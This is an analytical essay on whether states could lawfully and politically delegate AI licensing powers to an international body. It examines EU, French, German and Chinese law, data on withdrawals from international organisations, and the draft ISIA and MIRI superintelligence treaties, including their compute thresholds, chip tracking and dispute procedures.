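Member states can sometimes avoid these limits by delegating in their own name. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2015), Spain challenged the transfer of some tasks to the European Patent Office, an international body outside the EU. The office was to keep a register of EU-wide patents, collect renewal fees and reimburse translation costs. The Court held that Meroni "cannot apply", because the participating states had given the office these tasks as parties to the European Patent Convention. The EU is not a party to the convention and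 had not delegated any of its own powers.

Member states may be unable to use this route for AI, because only the EU may conclude a treaty that could affect common EU rules. The EU's AI Act already contains such a rule, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Spain made a similar argument about a separate treaty on a patent court, but the Court said it could not rule on a treaty between member states in that kind of case.

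The EU would therefore probably have to join an AI licensing treaty itself, which would raise the question left open in 1977 again. A treaty drafted as arms control might be left to the member states, since the AI Act does not cover military uses.

### Tribunals that would interpret EU law

EU law also restricts who may judge disputes. The Court of Justice insists that it must have the final say on what EU law means, a principle known as the autonomy of EU law. In 2011 it rejected an earlier plan for the patent court for this reason. That court would have interpreted EU law in place of national courts, which could no longer have referred patent questions to the Court of Justice.

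The barge fund was to have its own tribunal, with one Swiss judge and six judges from the Court of Justice. The Court objected that its judges could face the same question twice and would then no longer be impartial, although sharing judges might have kept the two courts consistent. It said the tribunal could go ahead only without judges from the Court.

The Court has accepted some outside arrangements. In 2002 it reviewed a planned aviation agreement with neighbouring countries. According to a summary by the legal database Lexploria, it was satisfied on this point because it alone would still decide whether EU institutions had acted lawfully, and its rulings would stay binding. In 2019 it accepted an investment tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada. That tribunal interprets the agreement, treats EU law only as a fact, and may not question the level of protection the EU has chosen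 for the public.

An international appeal panel for AI firms, modelled on the Rhine commission, would have to respect the same limits. It could decide whether a firm had broken the treaty, but not whether the firm had complied with the AI Act or whether the Act was valid. If the treaty copied its definitions from the Act, the panel and the Court of Justice could give the same words different meanings, and neither could correct the other.

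### France and the International Criminal Court

In France, the president, the prime minister, the head of either house of parliament, or 60 members of either house can ask the Constitutional Council to check a treaty against the constitution before ratification. If the Council finds a conflict, France cannot ratify the treaty until it has amended the constitution. An amendment usually needs a referendum or three-fifths of the votes in a joint session of parliament.

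The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire de la décision n° 98-408 DC du 22 janvier 1999* gives three grounds for requiring an amendment. The treaty may contradict the constitution, endanger constitutional rights, or harm "the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty". In January 1999 the Council found that the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) needed one. The amendment bill that the government sent to the Assemblée nationale listed three conflicts:

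- The ICC could try presidents, ministers and members of parliament despite their special protection under French law.
- It could try people whom a French amnesty or time limit protected.
- Its prosecutor could investigate on French territory without the French judicial authorities.

Parliament added a sentence to the constitution that summer, and France ratified the statute in June 2000.

The conflict over the prosecutor is the most relevant to AI, because a treaty that let foreign inspectors search a French data centre without French officials would probably need a constitutional amendment too. Pellet's *A French Constitutional Perspective on Treaty Implementation* draws guidelines from the Council's decisions. Binding majority votes on important matters threaten sovereignty, as do outside investigations in France. A grant is safer if French authorities keep the final decision or remain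 the only ones who act on French soil, or if the power is minor, temporary or justified by urgency.

A temporary emergency cut in the training threshold would therefore have a good chance of passing legal review. The power to refuse licences by majority vote is riskier, because French judges would find it hard to call advanced AI a minor matter today.

Pellet warns that these guidelines are very flexible and that the Council rarely explains its reasons, so negotiators cannot be sure what it will decide. Aloupi also finds "ambiguities and grey areas" in the doctrine in *Conseil Constitutionnel's Jurisprudence on Limitations of Sovereignty*. Pellet thinks the UN Charter and the articles of the International Monetary Fund would most probably have failed the test if anyone had referred them to the Council. He suggests a general amendment permitting such transfers, so that France would not have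 to change its constitution for one treaty after another.

### What Germany requires

The German constitution, the Basic Law, lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by statute. It sets stricter conditions for the EU, which the Federal Constitutional Court explained in its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty. Parliament may transfer only specific powers, and the EU may not decide how far they extend. The elected parliament, the Bundestag, must keep enough important decisions for elections to matter. No transfer may violate human dignity or the core of democracy, even if it is made by constitutional amendment.

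The Constitutional Court also expects an organisation to protect basic rights about as well as Germany does. A body that only licensed AI would leave the Bundestag much to decide, so it should meet most of these conditions. The main danger would be a clause that let the body redefine which AI systems it controlled.

Even after Germany ratifies a treaty, its judges can review whether the body given powers under it has exceeded them. In May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers in a bond-buying programme because it had not shown that the purchases were proportionate. The Court of Justice had already approved the programme, but the German judges said that its ruling did not bind them. The practical effect was small, because the central bank then supplied more documents and the Bundestag accepted its explanation within weeks. Still, Germany's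 consent to an AI body would not necessarily cover every later decision the body made.

A government can also misjudge the majority it needs. The Bundestag approved the patent court agreement unanimously in 2017, with only about 35 members present. In February 2020 the Constitutional Court declared that approval void because giving judicial powers to the patent court required the votes of two-thirds of all members. The Bundestag voted again with the necessary majority, and the patent court opened in June 2023.

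The two-thirds rule applied because the agreement was closely tied to the EU. A separate global treaty might need only an ordinary statute. An AI treaty that relied heavily on the AI Act might need the two-thirds majority, and seeking that majority would be prudent even if it were not required.

### Treaty approval in China

Under China's constitution, the State Council, which is the central government, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, and the president ratifies those it approves. China's 1990 treaty procedure law counts any treaty that differs from Chinese statutes as important, so a licensing treaty would almost certainly need the Standing Committee's approval. The committee also interprets the constitution, so it would both approve the treaty and decide whether it was constitutional.

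China's constitution does not say how treaties take effect domestically, and their effect varies by field. The Civil Procedure Law gives treaties priority over its own provisions in cases with a foreign element, unless China has made a reservation. In 2002 the Supreme People's Court told judges to apply Chinese law in international trade cases against the government and, if a rule has two reasonable meanings, to choose the one that fits China's treaty obligations.

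China used domestic regulations to control chemicals that can be made into weapons. The State Council issued them in 1995, before China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and producers of the most dangerous chemicals need approval from a Chinese ministry. AI licensing would probably work the same way, with a Chinese agency issuing or refusing a firm's licence. Other governments would then depend on that agency, because they could not expect a Chinese court to enforce a refusal issued only by an international body.

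The Law on Foreign Relations, in force since July 2023, commits China to carrying out its treaties in good faith. Under the same law, treaties must not conflict with the constitution, and applying them must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. A government could rely on the second condition to resist a decision, though this would be no excuse under international law.

China insists on consent in its official statements. In a 2016 declaration with Russia, it said that every method of settling disputes must rest on consent. That July its foreign ministry called an arbitral award against China over the South China Sea "null and void", arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. China voted against the ICC's statute in 1998, partly because the court could try citizens of states that had not joined and its prosecutor could open cases on his own initiative. In September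 2025 President Xi Jinping put sovereign equality first among the principles of his Global Governance Initiative.

These statements do not rule out binding decisions or inspections. China accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it joined the substitute appeal system at the World Trade Organization. In both cases China agreed to the procedure in advance, and neither body could extend its own jurisdiction. A fixed list of restricted AI activities would fit that practice better than one that a council could expand by majority vote.

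## Judging the political objections

Even if every court upholds a grant of power, it can still fail because governments or voters do not want it. Critics say that a state loses sovereignty, that nobody elected the officials, that firms or a powerful government will capture the body, that votes are unequal, and that supposedly technical decisions settle who pays. Researchers have good data on how often states leave international organisations, but much less on whether they leave because of these objections.

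### Loss of sovereignty

A sovereign state is independent, meaning no outsider can impose duties on it. If an international body can require a government to stop a firm on its territory from training a model, the government no longer has the final say there. It has also agreed to decisions that nobody has made yet.

Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, replies that the critics overlook consent. A state agrees to the delegation and can nearly always revoke it later, so she sees most delegation as a use of sovereignty. The state also benefits because other states accept the same limits.

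A state's gain from that exchange depends on its position. Suppose two rivals each value the freedom to train a dangerous model at 3, and each loses 5 if the other trains one. Without a treaty, both train and each gets -2. Under a treaty that both obey, each gets 0, so both are better off with less freedom. But if one has a technical lead and values its freedom at 6, it gets 1 without the treaty and has no reason to sign.

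Fear of cheating can also deter a state from joining a treaty. If a state that values its freedom at 3 obeys the treaty while its rival cheats with probability q, its expected result is -5q, which is better than -2 only if q is below 40%. Hathaway's argument about mutual gains therefore works best for states of similar strength that can check each other's compliance.

Hathaway concedes that consent does not answer every objection. Treaties stay in force after the governments that agreed to them change. By her count, the 187 states that had constitutions when she wrote had adopted 261 entirely new ones since 1960. An international body can also act in ways that nobody expected. The EU's Court of Justice decided that European law overrides national law and gives individuals rights that national courts must enforce, although the founding treaty provided for neither.

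Her main remedy is a right to withdraw, and this is where I think the argument is weakest for a treaty on dangerous technology.

A right to leave protects a state's sovereignty only if the state loses little by leaving, but then the other members cannot rely on the treaty.

Sarooshi (2004) offers a different reply in *The Essentially Contested Nature of the Concept of Sovereignty*, arguing that sovereignty has no fixed content for a state to lose. Philosophers call an idea "essentially contested" when people permanently disagree about its core meaning. For sovereignty, they disagree about which powers belong to government, who should exercise them and how. People argued about this first within tribes and city-states, then within nation-states, and now also within international organisations. Even a refusal to take part, such as Britain's decision to stay out of the euro, counts as a position.

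This fits the fight over the shipping carbon price fairly well, since the United States stayed in the IMO and argued about what its committee was allowed to do. But it does little to help a government that loses the argument and has to obey. Sarooshi also accepts that powerful states can push their own values much further than weak ones.

### How often states leave

The best data come from *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), which draws mainly on news reports and records 488 exits since 1914, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About 80% were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions. The 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022 average three to four a year, and the rate has not risen recently. Withdrawals peaked in periods of upheaval, such as the years just before the Second World War and the start of the Cold War.

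States are more likely to leave if their preferences have moved away from the other members' or if they are losing power. A declining state has a reason to force a negotiation now, because it will have less influence later. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore regard withdrawal mostly as a bargaining tactic. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that leave come back. The two researchers found no consistent link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, though others find that nationalism matters.

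If loss of sovereignty were the main motive for leaving, states would leave the most powerful organisations most often. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested this in several ways and found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal. But *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021), which used an earlier version of the same data with 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014, found that states were more likely to leave when a majority could outvote them or when independent staff held real powers. The effect was stronger for democracies, especially in organisations whose other members wanted very different policies or were mostly autocracies.

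Britain, for example, left the UN's cultural organisation, UNESCO, in 1985 after most members rejected its reform proposals. The United States left the UN's industrial development organisation, UNIDO, a decade later for similar reasons.

The two teams covered different periods and measured authority differently, and withdrawals are so rare that a few cases could affect the result. Both teams did find that a state is more likely to leave when it disagrees with other members. An AI body that included both the United States and China would have plenty of disagreement, whatever its formal powers.

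Neither dataset counts states that refused to join. The United States, for example, never joined the International Seabed Authority, so it cannot withdraw from it. States worried about a body's authority also tend to insist on a weak body before they sign. The data therefore probably understate how much authority deters states.

### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 organisations, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), followed a review he had requested eleven months earlier. For the UN bodies, "withdrawal" means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

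The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives sovereignty as one reason for withdrawing. Its other stated reasons include wasted money, poor results, criticism of American policies and "globalist agendas".

The list suggests that binding power was not the main problem. It includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee but not ICAO, the IMO, the IAEA or the OPCW, all of which have more say over what Americans may do. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and that only a handful are on the list. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions and funds. A few UN entries, such as the UN University, do not have states as members.

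The United States also kept its seat at the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and at the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. That fits the idea that a powerful state tolerates authority it can control. But the administration's review was still going on in January, so its decision on the organisations left off the list was not final.

In late September the United States gave notice that it would also leave the Group of States against Corruption, a Council of Europe body that monitors whether its members meet anti-corruption standards. Only Russia and Belarus had left before. According to ETV Bharat's *US Withdraws From European Anti-Corruption Panel* (2026), the State Department said that membership brought no "tangible benefits to U.S. national security" and that the era of "blank checks" was over. The department's stated complaint was about value for money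 rather than the group's role in judging its members.

Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) notes that the practical effect of the January order is hard to measure because the administration had already been disengaging from at least some of these bodies.

### No voters to answer to

The staff of an international body answer to dozens of governments, and no electorate can remove them. Sarooshi supports international organisations, but he warns that if states hand over governmental powers without the limits that apply at home, they give up "by the stroke of a pen" protections against tyranny that people fought hard to win.

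His solution is to transfer the legal limits on governmental power along with the power itself. An international body that exercises such power should follow the principles of domestic public law, at least as a starting point. If it refused an applicant a licence, it would then owe them roughly what a national regulator would, presumably including a hearing and an explanation.

Voters can also try to control the body through their own government's vote, but parliaments have a poor record of supervising that vote. Sarooshi cites a 1996 study of how national parliaments in Europe oversaw their governments' dealings with the European Community. In every country except Denmark and Britain, the specialised committees only received information after the event.

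A treaty can even help a government get around its legislature. Hathaway cites research which found that governments were more likely to seek an agreement with the IMF when more domestic actors could block their laws. The agreement then "forced" a policy that the government already wanted. She recommends that the United States approve more delegations by majority vote in both houses of Congress, as it does ordinary statutes, so that the people who make domestic law also decide whether to delegate some of that power.

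McGinnis instead wants a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate, because he thinks a delegation should be hard to obtain. Hathaway's route has a practical advantage for AI licensing, because Congress would probably have to pass a statute requiring the licences anyway, which would involve the House of Representatives in either case.

Democratic governments do seem to suffer politically at home for unpopular international decisions. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild describe three bad options for a government that is outvoted in an international organisation. It can carry out the decision and take the blame, refuse and anger voters who want it to respect the law, or blame the organisation and make the public more hostile to it. Voters therefore have some influence, but they may press their government to leave the organisation rather than improve it.

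Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that talk of withdrawal appeals to certain groups of voters when politicians link it to the national interest, citing their own survey experiment in the United States. Their brief gives neither the sample nor the size of the effect, so readers cannot tell from it how many votes the argument would win. Leaving an existing organisation is also a different question from creating a new one. To test support for an AI licensing body, researchers could describe the same treaty to randomly chosen groups, change only whether the body's licence refusals were binding, and compare the answers.

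### Capture by firms or a powerful state

Only a few firms have trained the largest AI models, so a licensing body would depend on them for data and probably for staff. Even without bribery, those firms could use that position to get rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot, and a powerful government could gain similar influence through funding, appointments or the location of the headquarters.

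Defenders of international bodies usually reply that companies can capture national regulators too, and that an international body at least has rival governments watching it. A Chinese delegate would have good reason to expose a rule written to favour an American firm, and vice versa. This protection is weaker when the leading firms in several countries want the same thing, such as a licence fee that keeps newcomers out.

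The evidence of influence is clearer for states than for firms. At the World Bank, the United States has the most votes, hosts the headquarters and plays an outsized role in choosing the president. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite these advantages to explain why it stays, so what critics call capture may also be necessary to keep the largest member from leaving.

The evidence that firms can capture international bodies is mixed. An American company runs Liberia's ship registry, and Liberia's tonnage counts when states object to an IMO rule. But most of the organised shipping industry supported a global carbon price and did not get it. In seabed mining, a firm dissatisfied with the international body found a government willing to license it instead. AI firms might likewise find it easier to persuade one government than to capture an international council.

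### Unequal votes

Whether an international AI regulator allocates votes equally or by computing power, the arrangement will look unfair to some countries. If every state has one vote, countries without an AI industry can outvote those with one. Weighting votes by computing power gives control of the regulator to the states that most need regulating.

Poorer states can also object that they had no real choice about joining, an objection Hathaway takes seriously. The United States pressed more than 100 countries to sign agreements shielding Americans from the International Criminal Court, and some that refused risked losing military or economic aid. WTO membership came with access to about 150 markets, which a small exporter could hardly turn down.

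She borrows a test from the philosophy of coercion. A proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave a state worse off than it ought to be. On this test, Mexico was free to stay out of a trade agreement with the United States and Canada, even if those two countries' earlier deal had hurt its exports, because it had no right to stop them from trading with each other.

Suppose that members of an AI treaty sold advanced chips only to states that accepted licensing. Under Hathaway's test, this would count as hard bargaining unless the buyer already had a right to the chips, for example under a trade agreement. Consent obtained through hard bargaining may be valid, but a government with no other supplier is unlikely to feel that it consented freely and may comply grudgingly.

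Equal votes carry a risk too, because the departure of a large member can encourage others to follow. Britain left UNIDO in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017. Organisations usually survive such departures. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, are sceptical of any general link between withdrawal and an organisation's collapse, although they say in a later brief that losing founding members raises the risk. But survival would not be enough for an AI licensing council, because without the United States or China it would lose control over much of the computing power it existed to license.

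### Technical decisions that settle who pays

A training threshold decides which developers need a licence, even though it looks like a measurement. Experts can estimate what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might be able to do, but they have no special knowledge of how much useful research a society should give up to make an accident less likely. If a treaty classifies the whole decision as technical, the people who lose from it have no obvious place to object.

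States may threaten to leave an international body when they dislike its decisions, as happened at the International Whaling Commission in 1959. The commission's members set catch limits based partly on the number of whales and partly on how much whaling they are willing to allow. Several whaling states were unhappy with their quotas that year. Britain and Japan dropped their threats to leave after the commission adjusted its policies, but the Netherlands left and came back three years later.

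The commission then agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Canada left that year and Iceland in 1992, though Iceland later returned. Japan stayed until 2018 and left only after many failed attempts to negotiate. Some members had come to oppose whaling itself, so better data on whale stocks could not have settled the dispute.

Defenders of technical bodies can fairly answer that experts know more than a conference of diplomats. This justifies having experts estimate the risk, but not letting them decide alone who bears the cost. A drafter can ask the experts to publish the likely cost to each group with every proposed threshold, and leave any compensation to the member states. The Lake Ontario plan included the cost estimates but no compensation, and shoreline owners were among its angriest opponents.

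### What each control fixes and makes worse

Drafters have several ways to keep members' consent after ratification, but a control that answers one objection often strengthens another.

| Control | Objection it meets | Objection it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Loss of sovereignty, for the states that have one | Unequal votes, and capture, since a government can protect its own firms |
| Weighted votes | Loss of sovereignty, for the states with the most votes | Unequal votes, and capture by those states |
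| Sunset clause, which ends the grant on a set date unless members renew it | Loss of sovereignty, because a new government can decide again | Capture, because a powerful state can demand concessions for renewal |
| Budget control | No voters, because national parliaments can question the spending | Capture by the largest contributor |
| Published reasons | Hidden costs in technical decisions | Loss of sovereignty, if the reasons reveal security information |
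| Independent review | Capture | No voters, because it adds unelected judges |
| Exit with notice | Loss of sovereignty | Unequal votes, because a large state's threat to leave counts for more |

A veto is probably the surest way to get a powerful state to join, but a veto over individual licences would let that state exempt its own firms. A veto only over changes to the body's mandate would do less harm. If votes are weighted, drafters can protect the weaker group of states by also requiring a majority within each group, as the Montreal Protocol does for developed and developing countries, but this makes decisions easier to block.

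Budget pressure sometimes improves an organisation. The United States returned to UNESCO in 2003 after UNESCO went through budget cuts and changed its hiring policy, although it also wanted international support for the Iraq war. But the United States has also delayed or withheld its UN dues, and a licensing body could hardly refuse a licence to a firm whose government might stop paying the body's staff. Licence fees would reduce dependence on governments but would make the body depend on the firms it licenses.

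Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend that all members review an organisation together at regular intervals, so that it does not have to respond to each complaint separately. A sunset clause forces such a review, but the organisation ends if the members cannot agree. If the grant of powers instead continued by default after the review date, a single unhappy member would have less leverage, but a state whose new government wanted to leave would also have less protection.

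Published reasons and independent review do the least harm to the body's ability to act. Confidential annexes can protect most security information. Firms with good lawyers will benefit most from published reasons and review, as the seabed contractors did. The quarrel over the WTO's Appellate Body shows that a state can come to resent the reviewers more than the body they review. Limiting the reviewers to questions about procedure and the body's legal powers should help, because it would give them fewer chances to make policy.

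Hathaway's defence of delegation relies mostly on one control, a state's ability to leave an organisation after giving notice. Most organisations make a departing state wait six months to a year, which gives everyone time to bargain. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. He won lower costs for the United States and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended.

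With AI, the waiting period could be dangerous. A state could spend it collecting chips and preparing a large training run, then start the run on the day it left. Departing states often rejoin eventually, and one that returned two years later would bring the finished model with it. Drafters could make the licensing rules bind a departing state for some years after it leaves, but that would give a government worried about sovereignty good reason to hesitate before joining.

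## What powers the draft AI treaties would grant

Two draft treaties on advanced AI are complete enough to read clause by clause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025), from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) reuses much of that text but puts the United States and China in charge. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Yudkowsky and Soares. Both drafts aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

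The ISIA treaty's drafters admit that they are not "well-versed in international law". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede in the abstract of a conference version of the MIRI agreement that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 therefore suggests a gradual path. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify.

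### Why the drafts regulate chips

Ideally, a treaty would ban dangerous abilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take, and more computation usually produces a more capable model. Large runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes a machine that TSMC needs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with the nuclear trade, where each item on the main export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

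A fixed limit on computation would allow more capable models each year, because training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself. The drafts therefore let an international body change the limit, and they restrict research that would make training more efficient. Both measures require states to delegate a great deal of authority.

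### The limits themselves

Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval, and a smaller one needs none. The limit is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and some developers had published theirs for anyone to download. States cannot recall the published models, but they can try to limit how much people improve them. People could keep using existing models as they are.

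The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which used about four times the permitted amount of training compute. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit as a safety margin, since nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous.

The chip rules support these limits. Within 120 days, each state must find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 "H100-equivalents") and place it in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at good efficiency, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a medium-sized run without approval, but could hardly complete a banned one. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could locate sites with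 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

The international body would also track each new chip from the factory onwards. It would get 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and sales to states outside the treaty would normally be refused. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could cap how many AI chips the world makes each year.

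### Who may change the rules

The limits are nearly identical in the two drafts, but the institutions are very different.

| Decision | ISIA treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others later |
| Changing a threshold | Majority of the council | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
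| Emergency change for 30 days | The director-general alone | The director-general alone |
| Exempting an activity from the ban | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, subject to a veto |
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency | An American and a Chinese inspector, who must both agree |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Both governments |
| Finding a violation | Majority of the council | Both governments |
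| Amending the main text | Every party | Both governments |

The ISIA treaty would create a conference, council and secretariat modelled on the OPCW's. The secretariat proposes a new threshold, and the council has 24 hours to look for consensus before it votes. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats on the ISIA council but no veto, and no state can opt out of the council's decision.

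In both drafts, the director-general, who runs the technical staff, can act alone if waiting would pose a security risk. This emergency power covers the training thresholds, the size of clusters that states must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Neither draft prohibits the director-general from reissuing the same change on day 31, although the council could dismiss a director-general who did that. The drafts also don't protect a developer halfway through a run that was legal when it began, so the run would presumably have to stop once it passed the new limit.

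In the MIRI agreement, the Coalition Technical Body has the secretariat's role. Under one clause the body "proposes" ordinary changes, while under another it can make them itself, subject to a veto, so it is unclear whether a change takes effect if neither government responds.

The broadest power is to restrict research. A division of the international body would classify sensitive research as controlled or prohibited, and could change the categories later. Each state would then have to stop people on its territory from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The ISIA treaty restricts any improvement in the methods used to build leading models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The MIRI agreement more narrowly restricts work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect, and it expressly permits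 applications such as drug discovery. The technical body would decide what counts as material.

The drafters point to a 1946 American law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it. Whether that law violates the right to free speech is unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine, *The Progressive*, before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would probably raise the question again.

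The drafts differ most on amendments. Under the ISIA treaty, a single state can block a change to the main text, and a change recommended by the council takes effect after 90 days if no state rejects it. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China can rewrite the whole text, and the new version binds every other party without ratification. The other parties may suggest amendments, but the council does not have to adopt them. Neither the IMF nor the Montreal Protocol gives two members comparable power.

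The United States and China could each block nearly any decision, while Germany or India would accept in advance whatever those two agreed on. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement could work without the two countries, because they lead in AI, and that a text is easier to update when fewer governments have to consent.

### Who approves a training run

Under the ISIA treaty, the developer's government applies for approval of a training run by submitting the training code and an estimate of the computation, and by giving the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run counts as approved, much as a seabed mining plan does when the ISA's council fails to act. But the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes, so the 30-day rule offers little protection against deliberate delay. The government can complain about excessive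 delay to the director-general or the council.

The MIRI agreement reverses this default. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can refuse or demand changes. The technical body handles the reports and keeps the list of methods the code may use, but the two governments control the licence. This applies in every member state, so a French university planning a medium-sized run would need American and Chinese signatures.

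An inspector might refuse to allow a training run in order to hold back a foreign competitor, and the draft does not list the permissible grounds for refusal or provide an appeal. The United States and China could retaliate against each other's refusals, but a firm from a third country could not. Retaliation might encourage restraint, or it might stop all medium-sized training.

The drafts also differ in how they treat developers' secrets. The ISIA must keep information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation. The MIRI agreement's technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, because each is supposed to check compliance independently. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices from a site, but a developer in another country would still reveal its methods to two governments with their own AI industries.

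Once a run is under way, either body can pause it if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers the run safe. Neither draft defines "worrisome", and an EU judge applying Meroni would probably find the term too vague.

Both systems focus on training. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence just by being run. If developers had already trained a model that could largely automate AI research, a treaty would also have to control what people used it for, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

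### Who judges, and who may act alone

Both drafts use the same procedure for disputes. A state that suspects another of cheating notifies that state and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the council takes up the case.

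The council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the state must approve the inspectors, and it normally faces at most 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the drafts call protective actions.

Neither draft provides for appeals to a court. Neither requires an accused council member to abstain, whereas ICAO does. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China can therefore each block a finding against themselves.

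The draft also lets any party with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence take protective actions, which include sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. The party should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and it must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action only afterwards, so a state can impose the most drastic penalty in either draft on its own judgment.

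Scher and colleagues argue that states would act anyway if they felt threatened enough, so it is better to write down the conditions. They also think an open threat deters cheating. Both points are reasonable, but the conditions only restrain an attacker if somebody can enforce them, and the United States or China could veto the council's verdict on its own attack. The ISIA treaty is stronger here because a majority could condemn any member. The drafters also cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, an awkward choice because nuclear inspectors then lost access to the bombed sites.

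### Certifying countries and auditing developers

Other proposals would give an international body much less to decide. In 2023 Robert Trager and others suggested that it certify national jurisdictions instead of individual firms. A country would qualify if its own oversight met international standards, and members would restrict trade in AI-related goods with countries that did not.

Belfield proposes something similar, with an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would develop safeguards, check whether countries complied with them, and help share the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to countries without a certified system of regulation. National regulators would oversee the firms, first requiring notice of very large training runs, then a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually approval in advance, as some already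 do for rocket launches.

This design avoids most of the American constitutional objections because the agency would never rule on a particular firm. But if a country's regulator had been lenient with one developer, the agency might have to refuse to certify the whole country and cut off its chip imports. That threat would also do little to deter a country that made its own chips. Belfield adds that the case for this approach weakens if developers learn to train models across many small sites.

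*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes relying on the AI safety institutes that several governments have already set up to test models. Above a computing threshold, developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

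| Proposal | Who decides on a particular training run | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| ISIA treaty | The agency | Loss of hardware, sanctions or force |
| MIRI agreement | American and Chinese inspectors | Loss of hardware, sanctions or force |
| Trager and others | National regulators | Trade restrictions on uncertified countries |
| Belfield | National regulators | No imports of advanced chips |
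| Scholefield and colleagues | The network of safety institutes | A pause in development |

A network that can pause development needs tests that people trust. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute does not think its tests can certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is not the same as helping an amateur make a weapon. Righetti, whom they cite, therefore wants tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

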